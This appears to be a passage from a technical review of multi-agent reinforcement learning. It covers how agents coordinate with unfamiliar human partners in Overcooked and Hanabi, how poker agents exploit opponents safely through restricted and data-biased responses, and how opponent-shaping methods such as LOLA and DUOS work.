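The level 1 agent scores almost 21 without any conventions. It does slightly worse than Other-Play in cross-play but much better with the human imitator. One likely reason is that Other-Play agents in Hanabi consistently learn to signal with numbers. They average 22.81 with another agent that signals with numbers, but only 4.05 with one that signals with colours. The level 4 agent scores 14.46 with the number-signalling agent and 21.78 with the colour-signalling one. A high cross-play score therefore shows that agents from separate runs of one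 method play well together, but people or agents trained by another method may still follow different conventions.

### Fictitious Co-Play

The alternative is to train an agent with partners who follow many different conventions. This is more useful when a game lasts long enough for the agent to see what its partner is doing and adjust. It would not solve the lever game, because a pool of self-play agents would all pull 1.0 levers. The new agent would learn to pull the one its pool pulled most often, and another developer's pool might favour a different one. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents in Hanabi and got poor cross-play scores, which did not surprise them given the lever game.

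Most of this research uses the game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both receive the same reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this test and found that agents trained without human data did very well when paired with copies of themselves but far worse when paired with a model of a human player.

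Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a remedy called Fictitious Co-Play.

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed.
2. Save each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end. This gives 96 partners.
3. Freeze these partners and train one new agent to do well with all of them.

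Partners trained from separate seeds follow different conventions, and versions saved during training differ in skill. Because these partners no longer learn, the new agent has to do all the adjusting. Agents that learn together as a population tend to converge on the same way of playing.

The agent did much worse when the early versions were left out of its training pool. After training with the full pool, the agent and a model of a human player delivered an average of 10.6 dishes per game across five kitchens. After training with only the fully trained partners, they delivered 4.7. When the agent was tested with an untrained partner instead, leaving out the early versions reduced deliveries from 8.6 to 1.0. Varying the partners' network designs as well brought no further improvement.

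Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with any other agent, and people preferred it as a partner. In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant said some agents got stuck until they moved out of the agents' way.

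The Fictitious Co-Play agent even outperformed an agent trained with a model of human play. However, the researchers recorded five games per kitchen and used only half of that data to build the model, so more data might have changed the result.

A pool of agents that all maximise the game's reward can also leave out preferences that people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every self-play partner makes onion soup, so an agent trained with them disrupts the plans of a person who prefers to make tomato soup. The pool needs partners with other preferences, even if those preferences lower the score.

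### Does a more varied pool help?

Adding partners to a training pool does not necessarily add variety. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) found that Fictitious Co-Play performed no better when its pool grew from 24 to 36 partners, and attributed this to the method having no mechanism for making new partners different.

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to create varied training partners. The model describes different styles of play, such as a cook who only carries onions to the pot, and then writes a program for each. The same model checks recordings of play to see whether each program behaves as described, and a second model suggests corrections. The researchers trained an agent with these partners and tested it with scripted partners it had not met.

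To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained Overcooked agents with between one and eight distinct partners. Every pool had eight places, so they filled the smaller pools with copies, and they kept training time the same. They repeated each condition five times. With one or two distinct partners, every agent scored close to zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the score with the worst test partner rose sharply, reaching an average of up to 39. Average scores improved by 34 per cent when the number of distinct partners increased from three to four, and then levelled off.

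The failures of the other methods suggest why. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play produced pools in which nearly every partner fetched onions, so agents trained with those partners never learnt to fetch onions themselves. These agents scored zero with their worst test partner, while PopGen's agents averaged 31.2 with theirs. PopGen's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.6 across five runs. The test partners were scripted programs, like PopGen's training partners, which may have favoured PopGen.

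Training with a more varied pool of partners can also make an agent cooperate less well. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) built a pool of Overcooked partners using a search method that rewards both high scores and unusual behaviour. These partners differed more in the tasks they performed than those in four existing pools, but the agent trained with them cooperated worse than agents trained with the other pools.

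To find out why, the researchers measured how much each agent relied on its knowledge of its partner. Each agent played half a game with one training partner, then finished the game with either that partner or another. An agent that has worked out its partner's habits should do worse after a swap. The table shows averages over six kitchens. HSP is the method from the 2023 study with the tomato example. The last column gives a normalised score with unfamiliar partners.

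| Training pool | Variety of tasks | Variety of skill | Loss from swapping partners | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 8.61 | 14.32 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| MEP | 6.65 | 16.97 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| TrajeDi | 7.24 | 16.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 7.46 | 16.36 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| New search method | 10.34 | 4.77 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The agent trained with the new pool lost nothing from a swap, so it had probably learnt to play the same way with everyone. Across the five pools, the loss from swapping had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the score, compared with −0.4 for variety of tasks. With only five pools, a random ordering would produce a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time. The new pool also had by far the least variety of skill, which could explain much of the poor result, since Strouse and colleagues had found that removing weak partners was very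 damaging.

The benefit of a larger training population also depends on the game. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) trained populations of one, two, four and eight agents in four games. Larger populations showed more varied behavior in all four games but performed better in only two, Overcooked and the team game Capture the Flag. In both, performance jumped when the population grew from one agent to two, and each further doubling added less. Capture the Flag ratings rose from 751 with one agent to 936 with two, 1,042 with four and 1,123 with eight. Population size made no significant difference to performance in a game of harvesting apples or in one of steering through traffic. This resembles the earlier finding that a change of partner hardly matters in games that need little coordination.

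These results are compatible if variety helps only when the partner's behaviour affects what the agent should do and the agent can tell in time which kind of partner it has. A longer lever game, with nine identical levers and ten rounds, illustrates the second condition. Suppose each partner in a pool always pulls its own favourite lever. An agent can guess in the first round and copy its partner from then on, which gives an expected score of 1/9 + 9 = 9.11. If the partners instead pull a random lever every round, two partners still rarely pull the same lever. But the agent's expected score is now 10/9 = 1.11 whatever it does, so it has no reason to watch its partner.

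PopGen's partners may have worked well because a cook who only carries onions is easy to recognise and leaves an obvious job for someone else. This explanation is untested, because no experiment has yet varied how recognisable the partners are while keeping their variety and skill constant. A developer can still run the swap test alongside any measure of variety, and check whether the pool includes weak partners and every role a new partner might take.

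### Varying the environment as well

In the 2025 study of cross-environment cooperation mentioned earlier, Jha and colleagues found that self-play in many environments can also prepare an agent for new partners. A habit that works in one kitchen, such as taking a particular route or using a particular pot, may be useless in the next, so agents are presumably less likely to rely on it.

Training in varied environments has a more obvious benefit when agents play in new ones. McKee and colleagues trained agents on between one and 10,000 versions of each game's map. Once agents trained on about 1,000 maps, they scored nearly the same on new maps as on their training maps. In Capture the Flag, the rating on new maps rose from 258 with one training map to 1,369 with 10,000. On the one map that all the agents had trained on, the rating peaked at 1,245 with 100 training maps and fell to 1,124 with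 10,000, so gaining general skill somewhat reduced performance on a familiar map.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that varied environments do not always prevent private conventions. Their foraging game has two locations, and the two players earn a reward only if both go to the same one and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many pairs of locations coped well with new locations but did worse with new partners. Fictitious Co-Play agents, which had trained with one pair of locations, failed when the locations changed.

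Their own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, combines the two kinds of variety. It trains six partners by self-play across many generated environments, saves early, middle and late versions of each, and then trains a new agent with these partners across the same range of environments. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination without success. Zhang, Liang and colleagues added a second task, in which the agent predicts the next state of the game and so has to anticipate its partner's move. Performance clearly dropped when they removed this task.

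In the foraging game, the combined method scored about twice as much as self-play across environments when both the partner and the locations were new. In Overcooked, it had the highest average score in the five standard kitchens, even though it had never trained in them and most of the other methods had. In addition, 73 people played one short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. Teams with the combined method's agent scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

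The pool was less varied than those of two other methods. On a scale based on how differently a pool's members act in the same situation, it scored 0.299, against 0.309 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.429 for CoMeDi, which deliberately trains partners to be incompatible with one another. However, the new agent did pick up information about its partner. A simple classifier could identify from the agent's internal state whether the partner was an early, middle or late version, and its accuracy rose as the game went on.

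### From simulated partners to people

Tests with simulated partners have been more useful for choosing between methods than for predicting scores. Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Co-Play both came first with simulated partners and then with people. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent.

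The self-play agent in this study averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, so that test gave little indication of how badly it would do with people. The study also counted the points people had earned before losing their last life. The drop would have been even larger under the stricter rule, which scores such games as zero.

Models of human players also have limits. One trained on a few games may miss uncommon styles, and a fixed one does not change its approach as people do. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh found that people playing Overcooked followed several conventions and scored more with the CoMeDi agent than with an expert human partner. Scores also leave out some of what people care about. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people clearly preferred the agent trained on human data to one from a population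 that had learnt together, although they delivered about as many dishes with each.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) builds some human limitations into the training partners. In its game, one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. The simulated partners react after about 140 to 190 milliseconds, must pause between actions and cannot see small changes in speed or tilt. Early evidence suggests that they play more like people than unrestricted agents do. In tests with simulated partners, agents trained with them did as well as those trained with the best rival methods. The researchers have designed a study with human players to check whether cross-play ranks the methods in the same order as people do, but have not yet reported its results.

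## Exploiting an opponent and adapting during play

Adapting to an opponent is riskier than adapting to a partner, which benefits both players. To win more than an equilibrium policy would, the agent has to move towards a counter-strategy, and it then risks losing more if it has misjudged the opponent.

Matching pennies shows how sharply the risk of exploiting an opponent can rise with the gain. Two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the agent suspects that its opponent will show heads, and shows heads itself with probability $(1+\lambda)/2$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. If the suspicion is right, the agent earns $\lambda$ on average, which is $1-\lambda$ short of the most it could have earned. If the opponent shows tails, the agent loses $\lambda$ on average and falls $1+\lambda$ short. Other games allow a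 better tradeoff between these two shortfalls, but *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no policy achieves one in matching pennies.

### Restricted Nash response

The poker study by Johanson and colleagues that exposed the weakness of ordinary counter-strategies also proposed a replacement, the restricted Nash response. The developer starts from a model $\hat\sigma$ of the opponent and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. The solver then solves a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability $p$ and can play freely otherwise, and the agent can't tell which is happening. The agent's policy in the solution is

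$$\pi_p = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\,p\,u(\pi,\hat\sigma) + (1-p)\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)\Big]$$

The resulting policy is an equilibrium policy when $p = 0$ and a best response to the model when $p = 1$. In poker, the researchers added a hidden chance event at the start of each hand to decide whether the opponent must follow the model. They then solved the game by counterfactual regret minimisation in less than a day on one processor.

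Take the earlier rock-paper-scissors model, which plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

| Value of $p$ | Restricted response | Earns against the model | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Rock, paper and scissors ⅓ each | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | Rock ⅓, paper ⅔ | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 1/4 | 1 |

Against the model, rock earns 0 and paper earns ¼, so the policy in the middle row earns ⅔ × ¼ = 1/6. It loses ⅓ to its worst opponents, which always play paper or always play scissors. Its total in the modified game is $p/6 - (1-p)/3$, which is above zero when $p$ is greater than 2/3. Always playing paper gives $p/4 - (1-p)$, which is higher than the middle row's total when $p$ is greater than 8/9.

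A simpler compromise is to play the uniform policy two-thirds of the time and paper the other third. This also has an exploitability of ⅓, but it earns only 1/12 against the model, half as much as the restricted response. It loses ⅓ to an opponent who always plays scissors and nothing to one who always plays paper. The restricted response loses ⅓ to both, and in return it earns more against the model.

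No policy with the same or lower exploitability can earn more against the model than a restricted response does. Let the restricted response $\pi_p$ have exploitability $\varepsilon$. Any policy $\pi'$ with exploitability of at most $\varepsilon$ has a worst case at least as good as that of $\pi_p$. If $\pi'$ also earned more against the model, its total in the modified game would be higher, and $\pi_p$ would not be the solution.

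The choice of $p$ also limits the risk. An equilibrium policy earns at least the value of the game, $v$, against both the model and the free opponent, so $\pi_p$ must earn at least $v$ in the modified game. Write $g$ for the amount by which $\pi_p$ beats $v$ against the model. Then $p\,g - (1-p)\,\varepsilon \ge 0$, or

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,g$$

With $p = ½$, the agent never risks more than it stands to gain if the model is right.

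### Restricted responses in poker

Johanson and colleagues computed a restricted response to each of the seven programs in the earlier poker table. They chose $p$ so that each response was exploitable for about 100 millibets per hand in the abstract game. The table shows winnings in the full game, with each response's result against its own target in bold.

| Response to | PsOpti4 | PsOpti6 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | S2298 | CFR5 | Average |
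|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | **85** | 112 | 39 | 9 | 63 | 61 | −1 | −23 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 26 | **234** | 72 | 34 | 59 | 59 | 1 | −28 | 57 |
| A60 | −17 | 63 | **582** | −22 | 37 | 39 | −9 | −45 | 78 |
| A80 | −7 | 66 | 22 | **293** | 11 | 12 | 0 | −29 | 46 |
| S1239 | 38 | 130 | 68 | 31 | **111** | 106 | 9 | −20 | 59 |
| S1399 | 31 | 136 | 66 | 29 | 105 | **112** | 6 | −24 | 58 |
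| S2298 | 21 | 137 | 72 | 30 | 77 | 76 | **31** | −11 | 54 |
| CFR5 (near-equilibrium) | 36 | 123 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 17 | 0 | 56 |

The restricted responses lost 12 of their 49 pairings with programs they were not built to beat, while the ordinary counter-strategies lost 42. Seven of the 12 losses were to CFR5, and none was larger than 45 per hand. Winnings fell most against the weakest programs, from 2,170 to 582 against A60 and from 1,048 to 293 against A80, although both are still six or seven times what CFR5 won. Against the three programs whose names begin with S, winnings hardly fell.

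A developer therefore needs much less confidence about who the opponent is to use a restricted response. By the earlier calculation, the ordinary counter to PsOpti4 is worth playing only if the probability that the opponent is PsOpti4 is above about 0.69. For the restricted response, that threshold is about 0.31. For A60, the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.08. Some confidence is still necessary, because every restricted response won less, on average, than CFR5 did against the programs it was not built for.

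In a further test, an agent had to learn during the match which counter-strategy to use. Johanson and colleagues gave it four, built to beat PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298. The UCB1 algorithm chose among them by their average winnings so far, plus a bonus for those it had tried less often. One version of the agent had ordinary counter-strategies and the other had restricted responses. Each played 50 matches of 1,000 hands against the four target programs and against two held-out ones, BluffBot and Monash, which other teams had developed independently.

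Both versions won more on average than CFR5 against the four targets. For the version with ordinary counter-strategies, this was entirely due to its results against A80, and it did worse than CFR5 against the other three. It also did badly against the two held-out programs, while the version with restricted responses won more than CFR5 against them. Two programs are too few to show how widely this holds, but the restricted responses evidently exploited some weaknesses that independently written programs share.

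The agent probably had little evidence of which counter-strategy was working. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) gives the standard deviation of a single hand as about 6,000 millibets. An average over all 1,000 hands therefore has a standard error of about 190 millibets, which is larger than most of the differences in the table. With so little information, it is very important that none of the agent's options does very badly.

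### Trusting the model only where there are data

The restricted response to S1239 won 111 per hand against it, while the ordinary counter-strategy, supposedly a best response, won 106. A true best response would have won at least as much as any other strategy. The ordinary counter-strategy was a best response only to a model of S1239 in a simplified game, and it had probably overfitted to that model.

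Restricted responses can overfit too, as Johanson and Bowling showed with a slightly over-aggressive program similar to one called Orange. The best counter-strategy in the same abstraction could win 28 millibets per hand from it. As they raised $p$, the response kept winning more against the model but eventually won less against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, a higher $p$ made the response both more exploitable and less profitable. A million hands of the program playing itself were no use, because they never reached many of the situations that a new opponent could bring about, and in those situations the model predicted a call by default.

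The cause is that $p$ expresses the same confidence in every part of the model. Their alternative, the data-biased response, sets a separate confidence $c(I)$ for each information set $I$. There the modelled opponent takes action $a$ with probability

$$\sigma(a \mid I) = c(I)\,\hat\sigma(a \mid I) + \big(1-c(I)\big)\,\sigma'(a \mid I)$$

where $\sigma'$ is the opponent's free choice. If $n$ is the number of times the developer has seen the opponent act at $I$, one choice is $c(I) = n/(s+n)$ for some constant $s$. Where there are no observations, the confidence is zero and the agent prepares for the worst, so the model needs no default action.

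Rock-paper-scissors has only one information set, so $c$ takes the place of $p$ in the earlier table. With $s = 1$, suppose the opponent has thrown rock twice and paper and scissors once each. The confidence is 4/5, and the agent plays rock ⅓ and paper ⅔. After 12 throws in the same proportions, the confidence is 12/13 and the agent always plays paper. That confidence is rather high, because a player who throws at random will often produce counts as uneven as six, three and three. With a larger $s$, the agent needs more observations to reach the same confidence. Johanson and Bowling prove that this formula gives the best worst-case result over a range of prior beliefs about the opponent, each worth at most $s$ observations.

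Three versions of the method avoided overfitting even at the highest confidence setting: the one using this formula, one in which confidence rises linearly over the first ten observations, and one that does not use the model until there are ten observations. A version that used the model after a single observation still overfitted, so the default action was not the only cause of overfitting. With 100 or 1,000 observed hands, the linear version gained very little but became only slightly more exploitable, except at the highest setting. It could also learn something from hands the program had played against itself.

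### Combining an opponent model with re-solving

Both methods solve a whole game in advance, which is impossible in no-limit poker without a coarse abstraction. Milec, Kubíček and Lisy´ (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, combined them with the approach of programs like DeepStack, which solve a few moves ahead at each decision and estimate the value of later positions. Within those few moves, the program assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$. It uses the same value estimates as for equilibrium play, so it can respond to a new model without retraining.

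Safe re-solving relies on the new policy's worst case being no worse than the old one's. An exploiting policy deliberately accepts a worse worst case, and the usual devices for safe re-solving then misjudge how much worse it is. In one small game where the true worst case is −3, one common device gives −3.5 and another gives −2. Milec and colleagues solve this by keeping every part of the game that the program has already solved on the way to the current position. The calculation grows with each step, so the method suits poker but not a long game like Stratego.

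The bound $\varepsilon \le g\,p/(1-p)$ provably still holds, apart from terms for errors in the estimated values and in the solving. In Leduc hold'em, with $p = ½$, exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The method could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium policy while remaining almost unexploitable. When the value estimates were less accurate and the opponent was close to optimal, exploitability could exceed the gain.

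The experiments in full no-limit hold'em covered only the version with no protection, which assumes that the model is exactly right. Given SlumBot's actual policy, this version won 1,774 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 1,388 for local best response. This shows how much SlumBot can lose to an opponent who knows its policy, but not how the protected version would do in a game of that size.

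### When exploitation costs no safety

An agent can sometimes exploit an opponent and still guarantee the value of the game over a whole match. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed when this is possible. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), an earlier paper had conjectured that it was impossible. Safe exploitation depends on what Ganzfried and Sandholm call gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium policy. The agent keeps a running total of what it has gained from gifts and risks no more than that.

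Let $k_t$ be the agent's allowance in round $t$, starting from zero. The method repeats two steps.

1. Among the policies with an exploitability of at most $k_t$, play the one that earns the most against the current model.
2. If the opponent takes action $b$, set $k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\pi_t, b) - v$.

The allowance can never fall below zero, because the policy in round $t$ earns at least $v - k_t$ against any action. Adding up the second step over $T$ rounds gives

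$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} u(\pi_t,b_t) = Tv + k_{T+1} \ge Tv$$

so the agent's expected total is never below what an equilibrium policy guarantees.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, so the allowance stays at zero and the agent can never safely deviate from uniform play, however predictable its opponent is. Adding Dud, the move from the discussion of diverse pools that loses 2 to each of the others, makes gifts possible. If the opponent plays Dud once against the uniform policy, the allowance rises to 2, and the agent can then safely play paper for two rounds. If the opponent plays rock in the first of those rounds, the agent earns 1 more and the allowance rises to 3.

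The allowance must be based on expected winnings, not on winnings that came from luck. Suppose an agent plays rock, paper or scissors with equal probability in the first round and, if it wins, risks those winnings by playing paper in the second. An opponent who always plays scissors in the second round will win 1 point from it a third of the time, so the agent loses ⅓ of a point on average over the two rounds.

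Poker does contain gifts, such as folding a very strong hand, but they are hard to count because the agent usually doesn't see what its opponent folded. To stay safe, it has to assume the opponent held the hand with which its action would give away the least. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how much an agent can learn about an opponent under such conditions. It requires every policy the agent plays, even one played only to gather information, to have a worst-case payoff within a fixed amount $\rho$ of a reference policy's. This allows the agent to experiment before it has received any gifts. But the limit applies to each policy separately, so a hostile opponent could reduce the agent's payoff by up to $\rho$ in every game.

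*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) adds a check before the agent uses a new policy. The agent proposes restricted responses based on the frequencies it has observed, then computes each candidate's exact exploitability in the original game. The size of the risk therefore doesn't depend on whether its model of the opponent is right. The method works only in games small enough for an exact best-response calculation.

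### Building a model during play

An agent with no records of an opponent can build a model of it during play. The simplest way is to count the opponent's actions. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent might begin as though it had seen one throw of each kind. After the opponent throws six rocks, three papers and three scissors, the model gives rock a probability of 7/15. If the opponent's policy is fixed, the model approaches that policy as the match goes on.

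An agent that always plays the best response to its counts is completely predictable, so an opponent who adapts can keep the same counts, work out the agent's next throw and beat it every time. Giving more weight to recent throws helps the agent notice changes, but it also makes the model noisier, and an opponent who knows the weights can still predict the agent. The safe methods above limit these losses but do not make the model more accurate.

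A good model of the opponent also helps little when there is not much to predict. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) compared two automated defenders of a small simulated network, one with an explicit model of the attacker and one without. In the last ten of 40 rounds, the defender with the model protected slightly more data, but the results overlapped heavily across random seeds. In rounds 11 to 20, the defender without a model did better. The attacker often chose its targets at random in the earlier rounds, and it could compromise at most one of six targets per round, so the defenders' scores could not differ much.

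### Recognising an opponent from recent play

Instead of writing a rule for building a model, a developer can train a network that reads the recent moves of a match and adjusts its play. The network's weights stay fixed during play. If it trains against a pool of opponents, it earns more by working out which of them it is facing. Suppose the pool contains policies $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$, which the agent meets with frequencies $w_1,\dots,w_n$. After the moves $h$, the best possible forecast of the opponent's next action $b$ is

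$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,P(h \mid \sigma_i)\,\sigma_i(b \mid h)}{\sum_i w_i\,P(h \mid \sigma_i)}$$

where $P(h \mid \sigma_i)$ is the probability that opponent $i$ would have made the moves observed so far. A well-trained network approximates this forecast without calculating it explicitly.

The agent can be confident in a wrong forecast when its opponent is outside the pool. Suppose the pool has two equally common members. One plays rock 80 per cent of the time, the other plays scissors 80 per cent of the time, and each divides the rest equally between the other two throws. Each rock the agent sees multiplies the odds in favour of the rock player by eight. Suppose a new opponent throws ten rocks and then switches to scissors. Each scissors divides the odds by eight, so the agent keeps playing paper and loses ten rounds in a row before it switches throws. It won nine rounds during the run of rocks,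 so the opponent gains only one point overall. In poker, where the stakes vary, an opponent could use this method to lose small pots and win large ones. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* warns that existing methods of exploitation are often vulnerable to errors in the model and to deceptive opponents.

Unfamiliar opponents can be harder to predict even when they are not deceptive. The network that Lanctot and colleagues trained to predict rock-paper-scissors throws was also less accurate with new bots.

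An agent that trains with a large pool of other agents may not learn to adapt at all. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob guesses the number, gets a reward of 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, and then learns the answer. Different Alices use different codes. A single Bob trained with a small pool of Alices did fairly well with new ones, but as the pool grew he settled on one way of playing for everybody. He could have adapted to any Alice with a consistent code by remembering which number went with each signal.

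Ni and colleagues' remedy for cooperative games is to train specialists and choose between them during play.

1. Train a pool of partners, and group together those that score well with one another.
2. Train one specialist agent for each group.
3. For each group, train a network to predict a partner's next task, such as picking up an onion. Train one more network on all the groups together.
4. Start the game with a random specialist. As it goes on, find the group whose network agrees most closely with the general one, and switch to that group's specialist.

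The researchers used a pool of ten partners in Overcooked and tested the method with ten held-out partners in seven kitchens. When both players could see everything, the method did at least as well in six kitchens as a single agent trained with the whole pool. When they could not, it did so in all seven. In the hardest kitchen, both methods improved as the pool grew from 5 to 75 partners, but the specialists improved more.

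The held-out partners came from almost the same training procedure as the pool, so the test did not include a truly unfamiliar kind of partner. The selection rule always chooses the nearest group, even when a partner belongs to none of them, and it compares networks that have all learnt from the same pool. A partner who changes habits halfway through causes a further delay, because the rule adds up evidence over time.

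### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning trains the learning process itself. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network called DUOS that acts as an agent's learning rule. The agent begins with a random policy and plays a series of matches against one opponent. After each match, the network updates the agent's policy using the agent's own record, which includes how often the opponent chose each action in each situation. The network has no access to the opponent's policy or learning method during play. Training rewards the network for the agent's results over the whole series.

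DUOS trained against copies of itself 40 per cent of the time, simple learners another 40 per cent, and players who nearly always took the same action for the remaining 20 per cent. Its exploitability in matching pennies, measured by training an opponent to exploit it, was 0.376 at first. Lee and colleagues then ran six rounds of training exploiters against the current version of DUOS and adding them to its training opponents, as in policy-space response oracles. This cut its exploitability to 0.144, compared with zero for uniform play. In a tournament against other learning methods, most of which it had not faced in training, DUOS beat every opponent at matching pennies.

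### Why a rational opponent can be unpredictable

Better learning methods can't remove every obstacle to predicting an opponent. If both players adapt, each player's forecast affects its own play, which affects what the other does next. In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer showed that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies they actually use. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed that this condition is hard to meet. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are suitably broad and each plays the best response to them, each ends up with a strategy to which the other had given zero probability.

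Suppose two players of matching pennies each believe that the other is tossing a biased coin, and each tries to learn the bias. The best response to a biased coin is always heads or always tails, so in nearly every round each player chooses a side without randomizing, and changes it as the evidence changes. Neither is tossing a coin, so both players' beliefs rule out the way their opponent actually plays.

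In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Foster and Young proved a result that holds whatever the players' beliefs or learning methods. In their example, two people play matching pennies for prizes such as ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other values each prize. In the first case, the players care only about the current round.

1. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same, given the player's forecast.
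2. A forecast depends on past moves, and at any point only a finite number of histories are possible. If the value of each prize could be any number in some range, the chance that a forecast produces an exact tie is zero.
3. Both players therefore choose heads or tails for certain, and an accurate forecaster would know which.
4. One player wants the coins to match and the other wants them to differ. If both forecasts were accurate, one of the players would want to switch.

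At least one forecast must therefore be badly wrong. Foster and Young extend the argument to players who think ahead, and conclude that forecasts in such games are far from the truth a positive fraction of the time.

These theorems apply when both players optimise and neither knows the other's payoffs or strategy. An agent may still be able to predict a program with a fixed policy or a person with strong habits. The theorems also don't cover every game. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class that includes coordination games, where accurate forecasts give neither player a reason to switch. Against an opponent who adapts well, though, a developer can't count on better modelling alone, and the worst-case limits described above matter more.

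### Steering an opponent's learning

An agent can also benefit from an opponent that learns, because the agent's behaviour affects what the opponent learns. Methods that use this influence are called opponent shaping. The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Agents that treat each other as part of the environment reliably end up defecting.

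The best-known method, LOLA, dates from 2018. Let $\theta$ and $\phi$ be the parameters of the agent and the opponent, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes $\theta$ to increase $V_1(\theta,\phi)$. LOLA assumes that the opponent is about to take a learning step of size $\alpha$, and increases

$$V_1\big(\theta,\; \phi + \alpha\nabla_\phi V_2(\theta,\phi)\big)$$

The agent can now gain by making cooperation more rewarding for its opponent, so that the opponent learns to cooperate. Two LOLA agents can arrive at tit-for-tat, in which each player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists three drawbacks of LOLA: it requires knowing how the opponent learns, it looks only one step ahead, and its calculations are very noisy.

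Later methods learn to shape an opponent by trial and error over many rounds of its learning. M-FOS uses one agent to play and a second to adjust it between episodes. SHAPER combines the two in a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next, so it can follow how the opponent is changing. DUOS belongs to the same line of work, although its training objective does not refer to shaping.

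In the prisoner's dilemma, both DUOS and a simple learner started by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the learner was cooperating 93 per cent of the time and DUOS only 16 per cent. To check that DUOS had caused this by changing its policy over time, Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. The learner then cooperated in only 14 per cent of rounds. When DUOS played a copy of itself, it cooperated almost all the time by the end.

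DUOS had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament even though it earned less than its opponent in six of eight pairings. The score counts only an agent's own reward, so an agent scores higher by cooperating for 3 each than by beating its opponent 2.1 to 1.3.

Shaping works less well against an opponent that won't change its behaviour. Lee and colleagues entered the version of DUOS trained on the prisoner's dilemma in a tournament of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both do worst if neither swerves. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained only against simple learners, which they could force to swerve, and they kept driving straight. DUOS did not give way either, so the agents mostly crashed. DUOS averaged 1.52 per round in the full tournament and 1.81 without SHAPER. A version trained on Chicken averaged 2.11 without SHAPER.

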